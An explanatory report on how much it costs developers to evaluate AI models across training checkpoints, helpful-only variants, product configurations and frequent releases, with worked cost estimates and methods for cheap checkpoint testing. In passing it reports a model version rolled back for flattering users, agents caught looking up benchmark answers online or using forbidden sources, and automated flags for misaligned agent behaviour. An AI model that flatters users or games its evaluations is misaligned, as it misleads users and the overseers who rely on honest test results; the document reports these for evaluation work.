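# The cost of evaluating AI models across training checkpoints, variants and frequent releases

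## The versions of a model and the kinds of test run on them

Developers of large AI models run tests, called evaluations, before and after release to learn what the models can do, how they behave and whether they could help someone cause serious harm. A developer rarely has just one model to test. It saves copies during training, then trains some to refuse harmful requests and leaves others without that training. It also builds smaller, cheaper models alongside the main one, sells the same model in several products with different settings, and releases an update within weeks or months. Any of these that can be tested separately is a *version*. Strictly speaking, a test result holds only for the version that produced it, so developers have to decide whether to rerun the tests on each new version. Rerunning them takes computing time, staff time and sometimes outside experts' time.

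### From pretraining to the next update

Claude Mythos 5.1, a language model that the US company Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, was developed in a fairly typical way. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic first pretrained it on public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Post-training then turned it into an assistant meant to act on the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

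Anthropic saved the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, at various points during training, which adjusts them. Each saved state is a *checkpoint*, which system cards often call a "snapshot". The checkpoint that a developer intends to release is the *release candidate*.

Anthropic also keeps a *helpful-only version*, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers use it to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. A helpful-only version is one kind of *variant*, a term that covers both models a developer makes from the same base with different further training and smaller siblings in the same family. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family has three siblings. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, and Sonnet 5.5 followed six days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) presents Sonnet as the faster, cheaper choice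 for well-scoped everyday tasks. Haiku 5.5, for high-volume work, was due some weeks after Sonnet.

Other versions have the same weights but differ in their *product configuration*, which is the combination of system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), tools, safeguards and amount of reasoning. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the general public on the same day. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for vetted customers. Many models also have an *effort setting*, which controls how much computation the model spends on reasoning before it answers. Each level of effort is a separate configuration.

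OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists six versions of one release: main, main-mini, thinking, thinking-mini, thinking-nano and thinking-pro. Five of these are separate models. Thinking-pro is a product configuration of the thinking model that lets it use more computation in parallel. In ChatGPT, a router sends each query to either the fast model or the reasoning model, and the mini models take over once a user reaches a usage limit, so one person can easily get answers from several versions in an afternoon.

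New versions to test keep appearing after a model is released. Anthropic followed Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announces an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Work on the two releases overlapped. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models for severe risks, dates its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, barely three weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released.

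Some updates change a model without changing its name. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back a new version of GPT-4o, then one of its main ChatGPT models, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI also changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the scores published at launch.

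### What the tests are for

Developers test for several purposes, and each calls for a different version.

During training, developers test checkpoints to guide the training, and there are many checkpoints, so the tests have to be quick. A test can even become part of the training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real use, and used the score as a reward signal to train the model towards less sycophantic answers. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score was then 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main. A developer who trains against a measure should expect that measure to improve, so buyers and regulators have more reason to look at OpenAI's figures from real traffic in early trials, where sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

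Tests for dangerous capabilities usually require a helpful-only version of the model. A model that refuses to answer questions about growing a virus can score low even if it knows the answers. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1 in red teaming (attempts by testers to draw harmful help out of the model) and in some automated biology tests, so it took several of the published scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. That snapshot also sometimes refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

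The choice of which version of a model to test can change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July, describes a test in which the model must plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well below the capability needed to run such an operation on its own, and the fully trained model refused. The refusal is evidence of how the model would respond to an ordinary user, while the helpful-only result helps in judging what could happen if someone got around the safety training.

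Behaviour is best tested on the version that people will use, in settings close to those of the product, because the settings affect the results. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Developers sometimes leave out parts of the product on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production, in which it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Those tests are a fair measure of the model's own training, but they probably overstate how much the product would let through.

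Developers also test models to publish the results. Customers and regulators want figures for the model on sale, which is the final checkpoint, and want to compare it with rivals. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' own results or from public leaderboards. Outside testers also use developers' figures. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). It ran only a small number of its own evaluations over 10 business days.

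### Question sets, agent tasks and tests with people

Automated question sets are the easiest tests to repeat. A program sends the same questions to each new version, and another program, often a language model, marks the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is a multiple-choice test with images, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 against an average of 0.221 for human experts. The main cost of a rerun is computation, which can still be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that it cost $8,708.20 to run one index of ten automated evaluations, some of them agent tasks, on one model at its highest effort setting.

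Even when a test costs little to rerun, the results may not be comparable. Anthropic updated the virology test to work with the effort settings of newer models. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old implementation and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard these deviations as meaningful differences in capability, and differences of a few hundredths between versions on such a test are probably noise. Question sets can also become too easy. By the time of GPT-5, recent models did so well on OpenAI's standard set of requests for disallowed content that OpenAI built a harder set from longer conversations and planned to stop publishing results from the old one.

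In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools, for instance by writing and running code. Each run takes more time and computation than a question, but nobody has to recruit participants, and developers run agent tasks in great numbers. OpenAI reports that a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, produced roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with its earlier model Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's broadest alignment test, an automated behavioural audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios.

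Agent tasks are harder to write than to run. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set that it hoped would give a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did too well for METR to establish that bound, and METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to get one from capability testing alone. METR could run the same 38 tasks on the next model at little cost, but they would be even less useful for bounding the abilities of a stronger model.

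Developers cannot repeat human-run tests at will. In *expert red teaming*, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they get. An *uplift trial* measures how much a model helps someone do harmful work, typically by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. With panels this small, testing the next checkpoint with different experts could produce different ratings for reasons unrelated to the model.

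Anthropic also paired five biologists with specialists in language models, gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an imagined crop disease, and had independent experts grade the plans. Ten weeks later it ran a similar but larger exercise for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that release, quotes results from two scenarios, each with 16 participants and a 16-hour limit. A developer can therefore pay for human testing twice in ten weeks, at least for its strongest model, but it could hardly do so for every checkpoint.

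Human testing also tends to lag behind training. Participants in the Mythos 5.1 work generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, probably because experts need days with a model while its training continues. Anthropic calls that snapshot "representative" of the final model, but acknowledges that some faults the experts noticed, such as overoptimistic plans and figures that turned out to be guesses, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant.

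### What a system card tells the reader about the version

A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a release, describing its tests and their results. The one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety as an agent, alignment, model welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which follow their own schedule and cover all of its models at a given date. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models and a section on the review that takes place before Anthropic deploys a model internally. A version that is never released gets no system card of its own, so a risk report may be the only document that covers it.

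Cards usually describe the version tested briefly, near the front. The Opus 5 card does so in three sentences under the heading "Model evaluations". Anthropic writes that it takes snapshots at various points in training and that other versions exist, including a helpful-only one. Unless it specifies otherwise, all evaluations "are from the final snapshot of the model and include safeguards". The exceptions are scattered through the rest of the card.

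The same passage in the Mythos 5.1 card is longer because Anthropic chose between two configurations depending on the test. The passage describes Mythos as having "no safeguards", so readers could confuse it with the helpful-only version. Mythos has the same weights as Fable, and therefore the same refusal training, but looser filters. The helpful-only version was trained differently.

Exceptions to the default can be easy to miss. Anthropic begins its summary of catastrophic risks by saying that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it describes the biology tests, which used the earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic may have meant "section" narrowly, but someone who read only the summary would be mistaken about which snapshot the experts had tested. Anthropic also gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, versions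 without it, or both.

### Three questions for each version

A *full pass* is one run of every test in the developer's programme on one version of a model. Full passes are rarer than the length of a system card suggests. For example, Mythos 5.1 went through automated tests, agent tasks and human red teaming, but these were spread over more than one snapshot, so no single version had a full pass.

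Whether cheap tests are enough depends largely on the *capability frontier*, the level of the most capable model that the developer has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 places that model below the frontier set by larger Claude models. For such models, Anthropic allows itself to omit uplift trials and other laborious work, which it considers unlikely to change the risk assessment. Accordingly, the biology results in the Opus 5 card appear only under headings for automated evaluations.

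A *carried-over result* is a result from one version of a model that a developer takes to hold for another version it did not test. OpenAI did this openly with gpt-5-thinking-pro. Because that version is gpt-5-thinking with more parallel computation, OpenAI judged the existing safety results to be "strong proxies" and did not rerun the tests. This reasoning is plausible for refusals, which depend heavily on training that the two versions share. It would be weaker for a test of dangerous capability, because the extra computation could raise the score.

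## Counting the versions and pricing the tests

A developer pays once to build a test and then pays again each time it runs the test on another version. Over a year, the bill for a whole testing programme is

total cost = Σ (*B* + *p* × *r* × *n*)

where the sum runs over all the tests. For each test, *B* is the one-off cost of building it, *p* is the average price of one run on one version, *r* is the number of repeats and *n* is the number of versions tested.

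Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations with 5,156 tasks in total. The company runs four of the evaluations once per model and the others three or five times each, which makes 6,252 attempts for each version. The evaluations it repeats are small ones, with between 40 and 132 tasks each, presumably because chance affects the score more when there are fewer tasks.

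### One-off costs

OpenAI's PaperBench benchmark took a lot of work to build. An AI agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a grader checks the results against 8,316 criteria. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) report in *PaperBench* that writing the criteria with the papers' authors took several weeks per paper. For a human baseline, they recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. These people worked part-time on four of the papers over four weeks.

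Some of this spending made later runs cheaper. Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so the team built an automated judge and checked it against human-graded attempts. The judge costs about $66 per paper, while a version using a stronger model cost $830 and was barely more accurate.

Other developers have found ways to keep *B* low. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 old competitions from Kaggle, a data-science contest site, into tasks for AI agents. Kaggle's public leaderboards already showed how well people had done, so nobody had to pay for a new human baseline.

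A developer may have to pay *B* again when a test no longer separates the best models. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped one evaluation from its index for this reason and upgraded three others. A developer who replaces a test and still wants to compare new versions with old ones has to run the replacement on the old versions too, which raises *n*.

### A worked example with older prices

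The example below is illustrative. The prices are published ones, but they come from older models, and the number of versions is invented.

Suppose a developer's whole programme consists of three items:

- **The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).** Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine agent benchmarks, which is $4,444 per model.
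- **PaperBench.** One run costs about $8,000 for the agent's use of a model and $1,320 for grading. With computing time, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the total at about $9,500.
- **MLE-bench.** Each of the 75 competitions takes 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or 1,800 GPU-hours in all. Hugging Face prices these at $2,700 and estimates about $5,500 once the model's own use is included.

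A full pass then costs $19,444. If the developer makes six releases a year and tests ten checkpoints for each, with and without safety training, it needs 6 × 10 × 2 = 120 full passes a year, which cost $2.33 million.

That amount covers one run of every test, and a single run can be misleading. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running every test eight times would cost about $18.7 million.

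The HAL figure is the least reliable of the three, because it averages over cheap and expensive models, and many of the models ran in more than one set-up. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through most of the HAL benchmarks at roughly $800. Adding up the most expensive recorded run on each of seven benchmarks gives $7,630. That total still leaves out runs considered too expensive, such as a benchmark that Kapoor and colleagues skipped for Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

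These are also customers' prices. A developer running its own model on its own computers probably pays less, though it doesn't have to disclose how much less. Even customers can pay very different amounts for the same work. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast replayed world events, reports running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through subscriptions of about $220 a month, and estimates that paying by the token (the unit of text that models process) might have cost ten times as much.

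### Testing most versions cheaply

The developer could save most of the $2.33 million by giving full passes only to the release candidates. Six releases, each with and without safety training, make 12 full passes, which cost about $233,000. The other 108 versions get only the agent tests, shortened to cost a third as much, for a total of $160,000. The plan costs about $393,000, a saving of 83%.

To save money, the developer skips the research benchmarks, PaperBench and MLE-bench, for 108 of the 120 versions. If a model became much better at AI research halfway through training, the developer might not find out until it tested the release candidate. The shortened agent tests also provide less information. Ndzomga found that keeping only tasks of medium difficulty cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and still ranked agents well, but predicted their scores on the full tests much less reliably.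 A developer can therefore use the short tests to see which of two checkpoints is better, but should be wary of using them to decide whether either has crossed a fixed threshold.

### The same plan at 2026 prices

A full pass of three newer tests costs about $9,754. The index that Artificial Analysis ran on Claude Opus 5.5 for $8,708 can stand in for most of the agent tests. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports a cost of $386 for 300 web tasks with the same model. For research, *ResearchGym* (2026) estimates just over $300 for model use and $360 for computing time.

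| Plan | Older tests | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One full pass | $19,444 | $9,754 |
| 120 full passes | $2.33 million | $1.17 million |
| 12 full passes, 108 reduced ones | $393,000 | $444,000 |

Testing everything now costs half as much, but the tiered plan costs slightly more than before and saves only 62% compared with testing everything. PaperBench and MLE-bench made up 77% of the cost of the older full pass, so skipping them saved a lot, while ResearchGym makes up only 7% of the cost of the newer one. Nearly all the money now goes on tests that every version still takes, even if in shortened form. A planner should therefore find out which tests cost the most before deciding which to drop.

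The two columns measure different things. ResearchGym has five main tasks, so it's much smaller than PaperBench, and its estimate dates from February, before the current models came out. Adding one more long agent benchmark could also change the total considerably. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems, costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of Earth-science tasks, lists a cost of $3,272 for Claude Fable 5 and less than $45 for each of the two cheapest models.

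### Why each pass gets more expensive

An agent works in a loop. At each step, the software around the model sends it the whole record of the task so far, the model returns an action, and the software adds the result to the record. If every step adds one unit of text, the model processes one unit at the first step, two at the second, and so on, for a total of *s*(*s* + 1)/2 units over *s* steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the amount of text the model processes.

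This is why input dominates the token count. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, input makes up about 97% of all tokens. Running 40 tasks five times each with Claude Opus 4.8 still costs only about $57, because each attempt uses about 50,000 input tokens. Longer tasks use more input and cost more, and test designers have been making tasks longer. In its June update, Artificial Analysis raised the limit on one evaluation from 100 turns to 250.

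Developers reduce the effect by charging less for text the model has already processed. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens of new input but $0.25 for repeated input, which cost $1 with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that the cut saved about $1.40 per task. Fable 5.1 still cost $3.76 per task at its highest effort setting, 20% more than Fable 5, because it produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Output costs $50 per million tokens, and a model's reasoning counts as output even if the user never sees it.

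The jump was larger when reasoning models first appeared. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and around $2,400 testing more than 80 models without reasoning. That is about $433 per reasoning model, compared with less than $30 for each of the others.

A smaller model from the same family isn't always cheaper to test. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per task at its standard price, more than the larger Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sonnet 5 at maximum effort took about three times as many turns as earlier Anthropic models on two sets of knowledge-work tasks. A planner who budgets by model size or price per token could badly misjudge the cost of testing.

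Harder tests raise the price even when the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives $10.85 per task on a later version of the index, apparently at the second-highest effort setting, compared with the earlier figure of $2.72. Part of the difference may come from the calculation, since the later figure is a weighted average.

Spending more doesn't reliably improve scores, either. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On one web benchmark, two combinations of model and software scored within two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577. Someone choosing a product can take the cheaper one, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to pay for several worse set-ups to find the best.

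In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier (2025) argues from two trends that developers should pay for expensive tests. Reasoning models perform better when more money is spent running them, so a thorough test of their abilities is expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, the price of reaching any given level of performance falls by a factor of somewhere between 9 and 900 each year. An ability that only a well-funded tester can observe today may therefore soon be within reach of many users, and a developer that tested cheaply would have had little warning.

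Events in July 2026 fit the second trend. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that performance close to the best available had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75. These are two companies' products, so the gap partly reflects price competition, but users get the cheaper capability whatever the cause. Cottier's range is very wide, and he says the fall may not continue at such a rate, but the argument holds as long as prices fall fairly quickly. The argument counts against a tiered plan that saves money by running every test at low effort, because low-effort results are a poor guide to the capability users will be able to afford next year.

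### Evaluation compared with training

According to Hugging Face, evaluation "still looks like a rounding error" for a large language model that costs $50 million to $100 million to train, but for some other models, a credible evaluation can cost more than the training did.

The worked example mostly supports the first claim. One release needs 20 full passes, which cost about $389,000 at the older prices, or 0.4–0.8% of the cost of such a training run. Eight repeats raise that to 3–6%. The support is weaker if all six releases come from one big training run with only cheap further training in between, because the year's $18.7 million would then equal 19–37% of that run's cost. The example also leaves out the cost of staff and of tests with human participants.

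The second claim holds for small models, particularly when researchers test many checkpoints, as they could with the 2,464 that the Pythia project released. It also holds when the test involves training. The Well is a collection of 16 scientific datasets for models that simulate physical systems. Training one such model takes 12 hours on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Evaluating a new design means training it with five settings on each dataset, which takes 80 runs and 960 chip-hours and costs about $2,400. The 80-to-1 ratio of evaluation to training depends partly on how evaluation is defined, because someone interested in a single dataset would need only five runs.

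Neither comparison helps a developer much in deciding whether to test one more version. Saving a checkpoint costs almost nothing, and a short round of further training may well cost less than a full pass at $19,444. Testing that version can therefore cost more than producing it, even if the original model cost $100 million.

Published accounts of computing use rarely allow a direct check. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which have up to 13 billion active parameters. Development work, such as trying out settings before the main run, took 813 runs and 680,000 GPU-hours, and had about half the environmental impact of training. The paper divides the work into development, training and use, with no separate figure for evaluation. It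 adds that most developers don't disclose even the impact of development. The development figure shows that work outside the main training run can be substantial, but it doesn't measure evaluation's share.

### Limits other than money

Even with an unlimited budget, a developer would run short of time. Kapoor and colleagues write that a single agent benchmark can take weeks if the tasks run one after another. They cut this to hours by running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines. But adding machines doesn't shorten an individual task. An MLE-bench attempt takes 24 hours in the original set-up and a PaperBench attempt takes up to 12, so a developer that wants results the same afternoon has to use a shorter evaluation. Outside testers also depend on the access developers give them. Starace and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet but couldn't finish the runs because Anthropic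 limited how fast they could send requests.

Computing capacity can also run out. In *MLExpert* (2026), each task in a 22-task version of MLE-bench gets one Nvidia H200 chip for up to 12 hours. Running all 22 tasks on each of 120 versions could take 31,680 chip-hours, or 3.6 years on one chip, not counting the chips that run the model being tested. A developer can rent machines for the agent's workspace fairly freely, but it has good reason to keep an unreleased model's weights on its own secured servers, especially those of a helpful-only version. On those servers, the tests probably compete with training and paying customers for the same chips.

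Testing at this scale also needs people who understand the results. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a set of runs, then had to discard the results when they discovered that the software around one agent contained test examples. They also found eight cases in which agents looked up the answers online. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 PaperBench runs for using forbidden sources, after an automated monitor flagged suspicious runs for manual review. Hiring doesn't quickly solve the problem, since Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write grading criteria to their standard. In the worked example, 120 full passes would produce 2,400 PaperBench attempts a year, and running each attempt eight times would produce 19,200.

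## Measuring progress during training with cheap tests

EleutherAI, a research group, released the Pythia models in 2023 so that other researchers could study how language models change during training. The suite has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints of each, or 2,464 versions in total. Nobody needs to run a full set of tests on every version, but a developer who wants to know whether training is still working, or whether a change to the training data helped, needs at least some results from many checkpoints.

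Such results usually come from an automated question set. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Asking every Pythia checkpoint all of them would require 34.5 million answers, while asking each checkpoint 100 questions would require 246,400. A 100-question sample gives a fairly good estimate of how strong a model is, but a poor one of whether it has improved since the last checkpoint.

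### When testing costs more than training

Hugging Face credits *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) with showing from the Pythia checkpoints that evaluation can cost more than pretraining. Perlitz and colleagues make this claim in one clause of the introduction, where they write that evaluation costs "may even surpass those of pretraining" when developers evaluate checkpoints. They cite another paper for this and don't calculate the costs themselves.

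*Pythia* (2023) lists the training time for one model of each size. If testing one checkpoint takes 1/154 of that time, testing all 154 checkpoints takes about as long as training the model.

| Model size (parameters) | Training (GPU-hours) | Break-even test time per checkpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion | 4,830 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | 218 |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | 469 |

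Running HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, on a model with 13 billion parameters can take up to 1,000 GPU-hours, according to an IBM estimate quoted by Hugging Face. At that rate, testing all 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model would take 154,000 GPU-hours, about twice as many as training it took. The ratio is approximate because the testing and training figures may refer to different chips.

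The claim therefore holds for broad tests on nearly every checkpoint of a model that took fairly little compute to train. It soon stops holding if the developer tests fewer checkpoints or uses a smaller test. Running HELM on 16 of the 154 checkpoints would take 22% of the training time, and a question set that needs one GPU-hour per checkpoint would take 0.2% even if the developer tested them all.

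### Fewer checkpoints and fewer questions

The simplest way to cut the cost of testing is to test fewer checkpoints. If two results look odd, a developer that has kept the weights can go back and test the checkpoints it skipped between them. But a short-lived problem may start and end between two tests, and if neither result shows it, nobody will look for it.

Asking fewer questions makes each result less precise. For a model that gets half of its answers right, the standard error of the score on *n* random questions is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). That is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and 0.4 points for 14,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

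Rankings can hold up well when models are tested on only a sample of a benchmark's examples. Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the results of 37 models on HELM, which has 65,000 examples in 16 groups of datasets. With a tenth of the examples, the ranking hardly changed. With one four-hundredth, the models still fell into the same small groups. Models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places, even when the samples were as large as the full benchmark. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to keep the rate of ranking errors below 5%.

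The ranking depended much more on the choice of datasets, so Perlitz and colleagues recommend saving money by taking fewer examples from each dataset rather than dropping whole datasets.

Perlitz and colleagues devised Flash-HELM, a procedure that tests a new model coarsely first and then more finely. It starts with a sample size of 20 and ranks the model against models that already have results. If the model is clearly too far down for its exact place to matter, the test ends there. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, then 200, then 1,000, and finally the whole benchmark, which is used for candidates for first place. Models outside the top 20 get only a rough position. On seven new models, Flash-HELM used up to 200 times less computation and placed each model within the precision the researchers had set for its tier.

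A developer can't simply apply Flash-HELM to its checkpoints, because nearly all the checkpoints of a small model, including any that had suddenly become worse, would rank at the bottom of the table and get the smallest sample. It would make more sense to use the extra questions on checkpoints whose first result departs from the trend.

HELM's ranking is also a problem here because it uses the mean win rate, which is the average share of other models that a model beats. Perlitz and colleagues found that the top two models swapped places depending on whether the table included a smaller model from the same family as one of them. The stronger model in the family gains an easy win on every task. Neighbouring checkpoints are even more alike than models in the same family, so a developer should compare them by score rather than win rate.

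### Choosing questions with item response theory

A random sample includes many questions that nearly every model gets right, or nearly every model gets wrong, and these do little to tell models apart. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, helps to find more useful ones. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

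Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% for a question with *a* = 1 and 95% for one with *a* = 3. With *a* = 0.2 it is only 55%, so the answer gives little information about the model's ability.

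Researchers estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination by finding the values that best fit a table of which earlier models answered which questions correctly. To test a new model, they keep the question values fixed and find the ability that best fits its answers.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 using a version of item response theory with several abilities per model. They fitted it to three-quarters of the 395 models whose results they had from a public leaderboard and kept the rest for checking. They then sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar fitted values, kept the most central question of each cluster and weighted it by the cluster's size.

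They combined this weighted score with a second estimate, which fills in the questions that nobody asked:

estimated score = (correct answers given + sum of predicted probabilities for the other questions) / total number of questions

With 100 questions out of 14,000, more than 99% of the terms in this second estimate are predictions. The estimate can still be accurate because the predictions are based on hundreds of earlier models. The combined score's average error was about two points and, with one exception, never exceeded four. Most of the methods also did well when Maia Polo and colleagues fitted them to older models and tested them on the newest.

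A model that behaves differently from its predecessors is harder to predict. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones, and after a rapid rise in capabilities. A half-trained checkpoint may also behave differently from the models on a public leaderboard, which are mostly finished.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

An average error of two points is large compared with the progress between two checkpoints, though it is small compared with the difference between a weak model and a strong one. Suppose a model's score rises steadily from 25% to 65% over 154 checkpoints. It gains about 0.26 points per checkpoint, so a two-point error equals the gain over about eight checkpoints. If the true scores of two neighbouring checkpoints are 60.0 and 60.3, the estimates could easily be 61 and 59, and the developer would think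 the model had got worse. Some of the error should cancel out because both checkpoints answer the same 100 questions, but a developer can't count on that.

Scores also fluctuate when the full test is run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of open models on 30 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models varied by 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of training. A one-point difference between two of those checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

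Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. To test whether this captures other kinds of chance variation, they trained 20 more models, ten with different random starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were generally noisy across these runs too (*R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Developers can therefore measure the noise using the last checkpoints of earlier models, which they already have, without training anything new.

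Averaging the scores of several checkpoints helps a little. Heineman and colleagues checked how often a comparison between two small models predicted which of two larger ones would do better. When models were compared on their average score across all 30 tasks, averaging over checkpoints raised the success rate from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual tasks the rate changed by about a point or less, and on a few it fell slightly. Averaging over checkpoints also made comparisons between models still in training more reliable.

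A developer that tests only every tenth checkpoint has no scores from nearby checkpoints to average. One compromise is to test small groups of adjacent checkpoints at wide intervals.

Removing the noisiest parts of a test can help more. Heineman and colleagues compared each MMLU subject's noise with its *signal*, the spread of scores across different models. The 16 subjects with the highest ratio of signal to noise predicted the order of larger models 2.6 percentage points more often than the whole test did. Perlitz and colleagues advised against dropping datasets, but they had varied the selection at random, while Heineman and colleagues removed the subjects with the lowest ratios. Ten of the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios were also among the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions.

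### Choosing questions for each checkpoint

The same 100 questions can't suit both a model that has barely started training and one that has nearly finished. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose new questions for each checkpoint as the test proceeds. Every checkpoint gets the same first question. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining question with the highest value of

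information = *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the predicted chance of a correct answer. For a given discrimination, the value is highest when *p* is 50%. A checkpoint that answers correctly therefore gets harder questions, and one that fails gets easier ones.

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the question values from 102 other models, then tested the method on six models with between 61 and 94 checkpoints each. They used six benchmarks and collected more than 13 million individual answers. To measure noise, they added up all the rises and falls in a model's training curve and divided the sum by its net change. A curve that only goes up scores about 1. They also checked how well a checkpoint's result predicted its rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. The results with 100 questions were:

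| Method | Rises and falls relative to net change | Average error in predicted rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| Questions chosen for each checkpoint | 6.1 | 8.7 |

The tinyBenchmarks set predicted ranks well, but its training curves were noisier than those from random questions. A developer who used it to follow a training run would see many rises and falls in score that did not reflect real changes in the model. Estimating ability accounts for most of the gain in predicting ranks, while adapting the questions accounts for nearly all of the reduction in noise.

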